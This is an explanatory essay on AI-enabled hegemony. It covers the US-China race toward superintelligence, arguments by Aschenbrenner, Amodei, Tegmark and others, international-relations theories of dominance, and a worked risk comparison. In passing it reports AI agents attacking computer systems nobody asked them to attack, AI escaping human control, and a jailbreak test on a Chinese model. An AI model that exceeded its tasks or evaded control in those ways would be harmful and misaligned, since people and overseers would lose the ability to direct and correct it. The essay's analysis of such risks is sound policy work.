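# AI-enabled hegemony and catastrophic risk

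## What is AI hegemony, and which states seek it?

AI-enabled hegemony is a position in which one state can set the main rules of international relations, and no rival can effectively oppose it, mainly because that state leads in developing and using advanced artificial intelligence. No state holds this position today. The idea has become important because AI is improving quickly, American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest systems, and some officials and executives, mostly American, believe that a country that gets far enough ahead may stay ahead permanently. Some of them want a democratic state or alliance to reach that point before an authoritarian one does. Critics say that the attempt could start a war or produce AI that nobody can control, and that success could leave a handful of people ruling everyone else.

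Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the top American laboratories think superintelligence could come within three to five years if larger models keep performing better. Other researchers are more sceptical.

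### The terms

A hegemon can decide what other states may do to each other without conquering them. In 168 BC, Rome governed neither Egypt nor the Seleucid Empire, but when a Roman envoy ordered the Seleucid king Antiochus IV to take his army out of Egypt, he went home without a battle.

Polarity is the number of great powers. A unipolar world has one, as in the 1990s; a bipolar world has two, as in the Cold War; and a multipolar world has several, as Europe did in 1900. Polarity does not measure how much a great power can achieve. In 1998 the United States had no equal, but India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons against its wishes.

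A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is much stronger than hegemony. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of advantages sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A state whose AI-designed weapons could disable every other army within a week would have a DSA even if it never used them. Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not be enough. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, but it still could not keep the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

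A strategic monopoly is dominance that includes the power to neutralise rivals' nuclear weapons. A state would have one if it could sink every enemy missile submarine, destroy every mobile launcher and shoot down any remaining missiles. Subnuclear dominance leaves nuclear deterrence intact, so a state might win any naval battle or cyber campaign and still be unable to protect its cities from nuclear retaliation. Showing that a state could achieve subnuclear dominance is therefore not enough to show that it could dictate to the whole world.

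Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, including mass death, human extinction and the irreversible loss of self-government. A nuclear war between great powers is a familiar example. The definition also includes a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if it took power without violence.

### Four claims inside the case for racing

People who want the United States to race for advanced AI seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the same year of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, treats these as the same idea as a DSA and splits the case for racing into four claims that its advocates usually run together:

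- Possibility: some achievable AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a DSA.
- Benefit: other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get a DSA, and to get it first.
- Feasibility: the United States can do this in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- Racing: trying is the best bet for making American values prevail, even if the attempt provokes rivals or allies.

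The possibility claim is only about technology, so it could be true even if the benefit claim is false. A small group, perhaps a government and its allied developers, would control any decisive strategic advantage (DSA). That much power might corrupt them and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Someone can also think an American-led order is the best available and still doubt that the United States can build the means to secure it. Advocates expect those means to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a stronger successor. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what conditions the process needs or where it stops. That objection is now somewhat weaker. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages are arguably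 visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. But faster AI research is still some way from giving a state the means to dominate the world.

Mateusz also argues against feasibility on the grounds that being far stronger often fails to bring obedience. The United States did not get the political outcomes it wanted from its wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being much stronger than its opponents. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently repelled outsiders. The island is a poor example because, as Mateusz partly concedes, industrial states have had almost nothing to gain by subduing it. The three wars are better evidence, but they mainly show that armies are bad at remaking other people's societies. Disarming a rival government is a different task, and it might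 be easier for a state with superintelligence.

Even if the feasibility claim is true, the racing claim can still fail because other states react. China might sabotage the American project or start its own, and it might strike first if it thought the United States was about to succeed. Finishing ahead of China would not show that racing was the right choice, since an arms race can leave even the winner worse off than before. Racing should be compared with the other options the United States had. If the feasibility claim is false but both governments act as though it were true, they may end up in something like the Cold War standoff, more heavily armed and with neither holding a decisive strategic advantage.

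These doubts do not imply that AI is safe. An AI system might be able to wreck a civilisation even if it were too unreliable to serve any one government's plans.

Advocates tend to defend the racing claim by saying that China will race whatever the United States does. That assertion is about a particular government, so evidence can count for or against it.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The bluntest official American proposal came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. It made a nonbinding recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions.

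The cover of President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan carries the tagline "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) records, and the plan opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The officials behind the plan mostly had a more commercial goal than the hegemony this language suggests. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The Biden administration's thinking had been closer to Bostrom's. According to the same article, it restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible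 dominance.

Trump's language has since moved towards winner-take-all. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of other leading companies agreed. The next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, Trump told reporters that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also thought winning would help deal with the technology's risks. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports that a day later he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but he did not explain what the winner would gain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a New York audience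 in June that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days after Bessent spoke, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*.

Chinese officials often use the word hegemony, always to describe other countries. In February 2023 the government published *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (China Daily, 2023), which has a section on "Technological Hegemony". It accuses the United States of using patents, sanctions and export bans to hold other countries back, and names AI among the technologies under American control. By its count, Washington had put more than 1,000 Chinese enterprises on sanction lists. In July 2026 American officials threatened to sanction Chinese AI firms over distillation, the practice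 of training one model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the threats a typical form of "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

China's accusation of hegemony concerns things the United States already does. The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong, in an article translated as *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, defines digital hegemony as the conversion of advantages in technology, platforms, data and rule-making into power over the global order. A state could have much of this power without being close to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). American officials who say "dominance" and Chinese officials who say "hegemony" are mostly talking about markets, chips and standards. Neither government has published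 a plan for complete world domination.

China also has ambitious plans for AI, but it describes them in different terms. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, across science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The document describes AI as an "international public good", commits China to helping poorer countries and names the United Nations as the main channel for governing the technology. In June 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson likewise told reporters that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

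In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China and without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). States have long gained influence over others by writing rules and hosting the bodies that discuss them.

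The United States and China held a first formal dialogue on AI when President Xi visited the United States in late September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and another round of talks is due in November. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, gave this account in an interview summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). He also asked for "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race. Yet on 14 September, the day of Trump's post, China's Foreign Ministry had also criticised the call for a slowdown.

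### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A state can want to lead the world in AI without racing to build superintelligence, and the evidence for the two aims differs. American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international AI leadership "beyond dispute", but stresses that Chinese leaders measure success by their own benchmarks. There is disagreement about whether Beijing is also racing to build superintelligence.

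Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little sign of a Chinese state drive for AGI and that the story of a race served Western companies. He and three colleagues then traced how American firms had used the story, and much of the Transformer article draws on their research. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his organisation needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, told voters that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

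This history is good evidence about motives but weak evidence about China, because people can profit from repeating a claim that is true. By Transformer's own account, the American alarm began with a real Chinese document, the 2017 plan.

The stronger part of the argument is about what the Chinese state is doing. The AI+ initiative does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also not made a concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led effort. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reached the same conclusion in April 2026, when he told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose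 technology and are not trying to reach AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*).

Matthew Johnson makes the main opposing case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025). He cites an institute for general AI that the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed in 2020, a 2023 municipal policy on "exploring new paths toward AGI", and similar programmes in Shanghai and Anhui. He also quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy and developing more advanced AI are two parts of one strategy, so evidence of the first does not count against the second.

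Much of this evidence depends on how the Chinese term 通用人工智能 is translated, since it can mean "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". The provincial contest for industrial applications that Johnson cites seems to use the second meaning, and Xi did not use the term in the April 2025 session. The Beijing institute is stronger evidence that China is pursuing AGI, because its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever-larger language models will produce general intelligence, which he thinks must act in the physical world. If Chinese scientists are pursuing AGI by that route, the absence of one giant state computing cluster is weaker evidence against a Chinese AGI effort than Transformer suggests.

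*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, appeared in the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces on 21 January 2025. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the armed forces' first large-scale computer wargame. The article gives the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", which leaves little doubt about how the term should be translated. Rong and Hu argued that AGI would favour the attacker, so that striking first becomes the best defence and war becomes more likely. They doubted that humans could control a superior intelligence, and they closed by telling officers to think about how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

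The article describes a worry but does not announce a programme, and its English translator found no visible follow-up in later military writing. It does show that some people in the system had begun to think through what a DSA would mean, which weakens Paul Triolo's suggestion, in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that officials in Beijing had probably not done so. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, and a secret project there would not show up in the civilian record.

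The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls superintelligence the ultimate goal. These firms compete seriously with American ones, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese state is organising them to reach these goals as fast as possible.

The most recent assessments take a middle position on whether China is racing to AGI. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and finds that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October that China "does not yet appear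 bent on racing to superintelligence". An American crash programme could give China a reason to start, and the prediction that China will race anyway would then come true partly because Americans acted on it.

### The balance in late 2026

Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, the computing power of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15%.

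Those shares are a year and a half old, and the industry has spent heavily since, so the five-to-one ratio may no longer hold. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories work with ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. His comparison is between laboratories, while the May 2025 figures cover whole countries, so the two do not conflict, but they cannot be used to identify a trend either.

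The United States has a smaller lead over China in AI models than in chips. In January 2026, Trump claimed that the United States was leading "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated the claim half true. Experts put Chinese models only a few months behind, though the American lead in the number and quality of chips was commanding. China's Commerce Ministry declared in July that some Chinese models had reached leading levels. In December 2026, the strongest public models were still American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models, which developers can download and run themselves, were some months behind.

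Companies, rather than governments, hold most of this lead. According to Segal, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union have fewer resources of every kind. They hope to make the AI world multipolar by specialising in one part of the supply chain or by adopting AI faster than the leaders.

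The value of a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI improves afterwards. If progress is steady, the follower's models are only a few months behind and can do nearly everything the leader's can. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, Segal expects the gap between the AI powers and everyone else to widen until the rest can never catch up, and the same process might open a gap between the United States and China. Even then, CNAS argues, a state that built AGI first would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a tolerable cost, and it might fail at some of these.

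## Why do some argue that the world is safer if one state leads?

People who want one state to lead in AI mostly give reasons such as security and wealth. Some also argue that a clear leader would make a global catastrophe less likely, which would benefit even the states that fall behind. They draw on an old idea from international relations, that great powers fight less when one is far stronger than the rest. They add a newer idea about AI, that the first state to build superintelligence will need time to make it safe and can only get that time by being well ahead.

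### A lead that a state can spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the newer idea its fullest form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. His argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete to build it, and will do so once its leaders understand what is at stake.
3. Making superintelligence safe will take time, just when progress is fastest.
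4. No treaty can supply that time, because each side would gain too much by cheating.
5. An alliance of democracies with a large lead could slow down when it had to, and could then bring the rest of the world to accept safety rules.

Aschenbrenner's model for the military advantage of superintelligence is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could open a similar gap. He thinks China could reach superintelligence first by stealing American algorithms and building power plants and data centres faster than the United States.

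Making AI safe takes time. A developer might have to pause for six months when progress is fastest, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A developer with a two-year lead could do either and stay in first place, which Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in" part of the lead, but one with a two-month lead could not. A leader might not choose to use its lead this way.

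Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of weapons and neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, since a state that cheated for a few months could overpower everyone who had complied. This reasoning only works if a few months would be decisive. If it takes years to turn better AI into better weapons, the other states have time to notice the cheating and respond, and a treaty becomes much easier to keep.

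Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win the AI race. The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, "the only path that's been shown to work". The history does not fit this comparison very well. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and the two superpowers drafted it together. American protection did help persuade allies such as West Germany and Japan to do without nuclear weapons. The precedent therefore suggests that a strong state can restrain its allies, but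 gives much less reason to think it can get a rival to accept limits.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case with two scenarios. In one, Washington stops Chinese laboratories from smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing and would make governments afraid to regulate.

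Anthropic also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. When an American government centre tested a DeepSeek model using a common jailbreaking technique, a way around a model's safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to be wary of its forecasts, but it did not run this test.

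Anthropic also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. That seems more realistic than one decisive moment, but the lead becomes harder to use for safety. If the United States never clearly wins, every month of its lead that it gives up for safety brings it closer to losing it.

The company's chief executive faced this problem a few months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his September call for a slowdown: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, a limit that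 Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, singles out for criticism.

In May, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", and in December it was still a matter of months. That is too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. He needs either a much larger lead or an agreement with China, and he proposes pursuing both. The United States would keep its export controls on chips while seeking to coordinate with Beijing on safety.

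### A coalition of democracies

The leader in these proposals is often an alliance. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries (quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, physicist Max Tegmark's October 2024 reply). According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), Amodei hoped that the coalition could turn its superiority into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, after which liberal democracy seemed for a while to have no serious rival.

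In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei set out the coalition's terms of membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also follow common safety rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Amodei wants the coalition to grow by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage, ideally until the whole world has joined. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

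An alliance of sovereign states is not a hegemon, but this one would depend heavily on the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Most members would rely on it for the main benefit of membership. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have some power of their own, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that the dangers Amodei describes, such as a biological weapon or an AI system that has escaped control, would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition. The institute argues that a scheme that leaves out much of the world will struggle to get verification and legitimacy. Amodei can reply that he wants new members and safety talks with China, which goes some way towards legitimacy. Verification is harder, because a country has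 little reason to open its data centres to inspectors from the states that are denying it chips.

Bill Drexel supports the same policy because he is pessimistic about diplomacy. His CNAS report *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) rates the potential for American and Chinese cooperation as low on the norms of war and on genetic engineering, negligible on the use of AI to strengthen the state, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. Drexel argues that if two powers cannot cooperate and are nearly equal, each will drop any standard that the other ignores. He therefore considers near-equality dangerous in itself and thinks the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority". He expects safety advocates to object that a race for supremacy makes AI development less responsible. He answers that the competition is already under way and that there are "no better feasible alternatives".

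Cooperation has since gone slightly better than Drexel's ratings would suggest, but the incident-reporting channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a small step in the area where he was least pessimistic. A bigger difficulty for his argument is that, by CNAS's own account, America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate. If an advantage in AI is equally brief, the United States and China will end up nearly equal and uncooperative again, but with more dangerous technology.

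### Is a world with one great power more peaceful?

The older idea, that international order needs a dominant state to maintain it, began in economics. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A stabiliser keeps its markets open when others close theirs, and lends during a panic. Every country benefits from this whether or not it contributes, so only a very large one gains enough to do it alone. Political scientists developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory.

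AI safety poses a partly similar problem. If one country finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and publishes it, everyone is safer, so smaller countries may leave the cost to others. A dominant state would have the most to lose, so it might pay for the work itself. But Kindleberger's own example is a reason not to rely on this. In 1929 the United States, then the world's strongest economy, had the means to stabilise the world economy but did not.

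Robert Gilpin applied the theory to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that the winner of a great war writes the rules and enforces them. Over time, enforcement costs more, other states grow faster, and the rules no longer match the distribution of power. In the past, another great war has usually resolved this mismatch. Gilpin therefore agrees with advocates of leadership that a dominant state can keep order, but he expects its dominance to end badly.

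William Wohlforth was more optimistic. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that the United States led in every kind of power, and by so much that no other state or likely alliance could hope to match it. He thought this removed competition for first place, one of the main causes of great-power war, and gave weaker states less reason to arm against each other. His argument depends on the size of the gap, because a narrow lead would invite a challenge. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point when he compares a two-month lead with a two-year one.

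According to power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order becomes about as powerful as the dominant one. A large gap in power should therefore make war less likely. But the theory is much less reassuring for a state that wants a large lead and does not yet have one. The United States and China are much closer in power now than they were in 1999, and China might resist being left behind.

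Kenneth Waltz thought that a world with two great powers was safer than a world with one or several. In a bipolar world, he argued in 1964, each power knows whom to fear and watches the other constantly. Each also relies on its own strength, so a defecting ally cannot upset the balance. After the Cold War he added that unipolarity was the least durable arrangement, because a dominant state takes on too much abroad and weaker states worry about how it will use its power later, even if it behaves well now.

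Advocates of an AI lead answer that the Cold War is a poor argument for a world with two rival powers. Aschenbrenner writes that the world survived it with "too much luck". He also expects superintelligence to keep producing new weapons that upset deterrence, whereas Cold War stability depended on each side keeping a secure second strike for decades. This is a good reason to doubt that two rivals with superintelligence would be as stable as the United States and the Soviet Union, but it does not show that one of them could get far enough ahead to end the rivalry.

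Nuno Monteiro disputed the claim that unipolarity is peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), he calculated that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the time the country had spent at war. The United States fought Iraq twice, Serbia and Afghanistan in those decades. Monteiro argued that a small state that quarrels with the only great power cannot find another to protect it, so it has to give in, fight, or get a deterrent of its own, as North Korea did when it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

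Those wars killed many people, but none was a global catastrophe. Monteiro's figures refute the claim that a dominant state brings peace in general, but not the narrower claim that it prevents wars between great powers, which are the wars most likely to kill hundreds of millions. The evidence for the narrower claim is also weak, because modern history includes only one bipolar period and one unipolar period, and nuclear weapons existed throughout both. Those weapons may have prevented war among the strongest states regardless of how many great powers there were.

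### The singleton and the problem of many actors

Bostrom has a different argument for concentrated authority, which has little to do with wars between great powers. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", in the definition quoted by Amadori and colleagues. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton may be good or bad, and it could be a dominant state, a world government that states created by treaty, or an AI system.

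Such an agency might be useful if a technology let many people cause mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Deterrence would not help much, since a few people in any large population want to destroy things regardless of the consequences. If 1,000 groups could each build such a weapon, and each had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it that year would be about 63%. Bostrom argues that a world facing such a technology would need very effective policing inside every country and a way to make every government cooperate.

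North Korea already has a biological weapons programme, which Aschenbrenner suspects is limited mainly by the skill of a small group of scientists. He argues that millions of superintelligent AI systems would remove that limit, but that a leading state could keep the most dangerous systems away from countries like North Korea, much as the United States has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

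But Bostrom's argument requires much more power than hegemony provides. A dominant United States could not prevent the nuclear tests of 1998, and test sites are far easier to find than a small biology laboratory. A state with subnuclear dominance could not force a nuclear-armed rival to accept its inspectors. The leader would also have to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and the best downloadable models are not far behind the strongest ones. A one-year lead delays misuse by about a year unless the leader can stop others from catching up.

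The argument is also not a reason to prefer a bid for dominance to an agreement, because a treaty with strong enough inspections would provide the same protection. Bostrom does not claim to know that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he recognises that the powers needed to protect it could be used for tyranny.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

*The Hopium Wars* disputes the assumption that the leading state would control the AI it built. If the United States races China to AGI, Tegmark writes, "the only winners will be machines". He calls this a suicide race. Developers do not know how to control systems much more intelligent than people, so the first state to build AGI would only be the first to lose control of it. He would prefer governments to hold back from AGI and pursue "tool AI", which people can direct to particular tasks.

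Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines and find that people who expect one state to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether the builders of superintelligence can control it. Aschenbrenner wants a lead because he expects extreme safety risks.

Much therefore depends on how long it takes to learn to control superintelligence. If it takes two years, a country with a two-year lead has enough time, unlike one with a two-month lead. If it takes 20 years, neither lead is long enough and Tegmark is right. If it turns out to be easy, a lead hardly matters for safety. The argument for a healthy lead is strongest if the problem is moderately hard, and nobody knows whether it is.

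Advocates answer Tegmark in two ways. First, they say that the United States cannot choose a world without AGI, because if it holds back, China may build AGI with fewer precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This answer is weakened by the fact that, in late 2026, the Chinese state did not appear to be racing to superintelligence. Second, advocates say that care can reduce the danger. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the outcome depends on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold back when something looks wrong. He acknowledged the tension between speed and care in a January 2026 essay. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*,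 he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that the same systems in China will obey the state that owns them. This criticism is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misaligned AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei's remark that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks is more open to criticism, since it fits poorly with his account of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

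Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country can have the best model while another has more robots or better cyber defences, and a lead matters militarily only if it changes what one side can do to the other. An eight-month lead on a benchmark does not mean eight months of safety from Chinese weapons, so a government that tried to use up its lead would not know how much it had. A large lead might also convince Beijing that its chance to act was running out, and provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

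Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism", and scholars of international relations have found it too confident about what would happen after one state won the AI race. AI may progress gradually from very capable to superintelligent. In that case, there would be no moment when the leader's rivals knew they had lost and therefore had to accept its offer. The leader would have to impose safety rules on governments that were still catching up, probably by threatening force. Not all of these critics want to abandon the American lead. Some would keep export controls on the most dangerous technology while negotiating shared rules, which is close to what Amodei now proposes.

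### Comparing a one-off risk with a yearly risk

People who favour a bid for dominance often accept that it would be dangerous, but think the danger would pass, while rivalry would remain dangerous every year. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when this reasoning works. Suppose that a bid has a single 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the risk falls to zero if it succeeds, while continued rivalry has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year.

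The chance of getting through *n* years of rivalry without a catastrophe is 0.998ⁿ, and the chance of getting through the bid without one is 0.9. These are equal when *n* = ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.998, or about 53 years. Rivalry is therefore safer over 20 years, with a total risk of about 4% against 10% for the bid, but more dangerous over a century, when its total risk reaches about 18%.

The answer changes a great deal if dominance is temporary. If it lasts 20 years and the old rivalry then returns, the bid avoids about 4 percentage points of risk from rivalry but adds 10 of its own. After a century the total risk is about 23% with the bid and 18% without it, and it remains higher with the bid over any longer period. On these numbers, dominance has to last more than 53 years for the bid to reduce total risk. This is a problem for the argument if Waltz and Gilpin are right that dominance does not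 last.

Dominance may also carry a yearly risk of catastrophe. The dominant state could lose control of a later AI system, or a small group could seize the government and become impossible to remove, which also counts as a catastrophe. If that risk is half as large as the yearly risk from rivalry, a bid for dominance becomes the safer choice only after about 105 years, and if the two risks are equal, it never does.

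| Assumption changed | Years until the bid is safer |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Dominance lasts only 20 years | Never |
| Dominance has a yearly risk of 0.1% | 105 |
| Dominance has a yearly risk of 0.15% | 210 |
| Dominance has a yearly risk of 0.2% or more | Never |
| Half of the bids that avoid catastrophe fail, and rivalry continues | 100 |
| Rivalry also has a one-off risk of 8% | 11 |

The last row contains the advocates' best reply. The example attributes the whole 10% risk to the bid, but if Drexel is right that the competition will continue anyway, the rivals will build dangerous AI whether or not one of them tries to dominate. If rivalry also has a one-off risk of 8%, the bid adds only 2 percentage points and makes up for that added risk in about 11 years. Two people can therefore agree that a bid has a 10% chance of ending in disaster but disagree about whether to make it, because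 they disagree about what would happen without it.

The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who could rebuild, but humanity could not recover from extinction or a permanent dictatorship. If the bid mostly risks those permanent outcomes and rivalry mostly risks nuclear war, a 10% risk is much worse than it looks.

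Amodei's objection to the dice also applies here, because neither figure is fixed. If a large lead let developers work slowly enough to cut the one-off risk to 2%, the bid would become the safer choice after ten years. If a close race raised that risk to 30%, the bid would take 178 years to become the safer choice.

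## How could a lead in AI become dominance over other states?

According to CNAS, AGI could shift power between the United States and China in five ways: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and the political effects that follow. The first three could strengthen whichever state gets AGI first, but the other two could weaken it, for example if a government lost control of its own AI systems.

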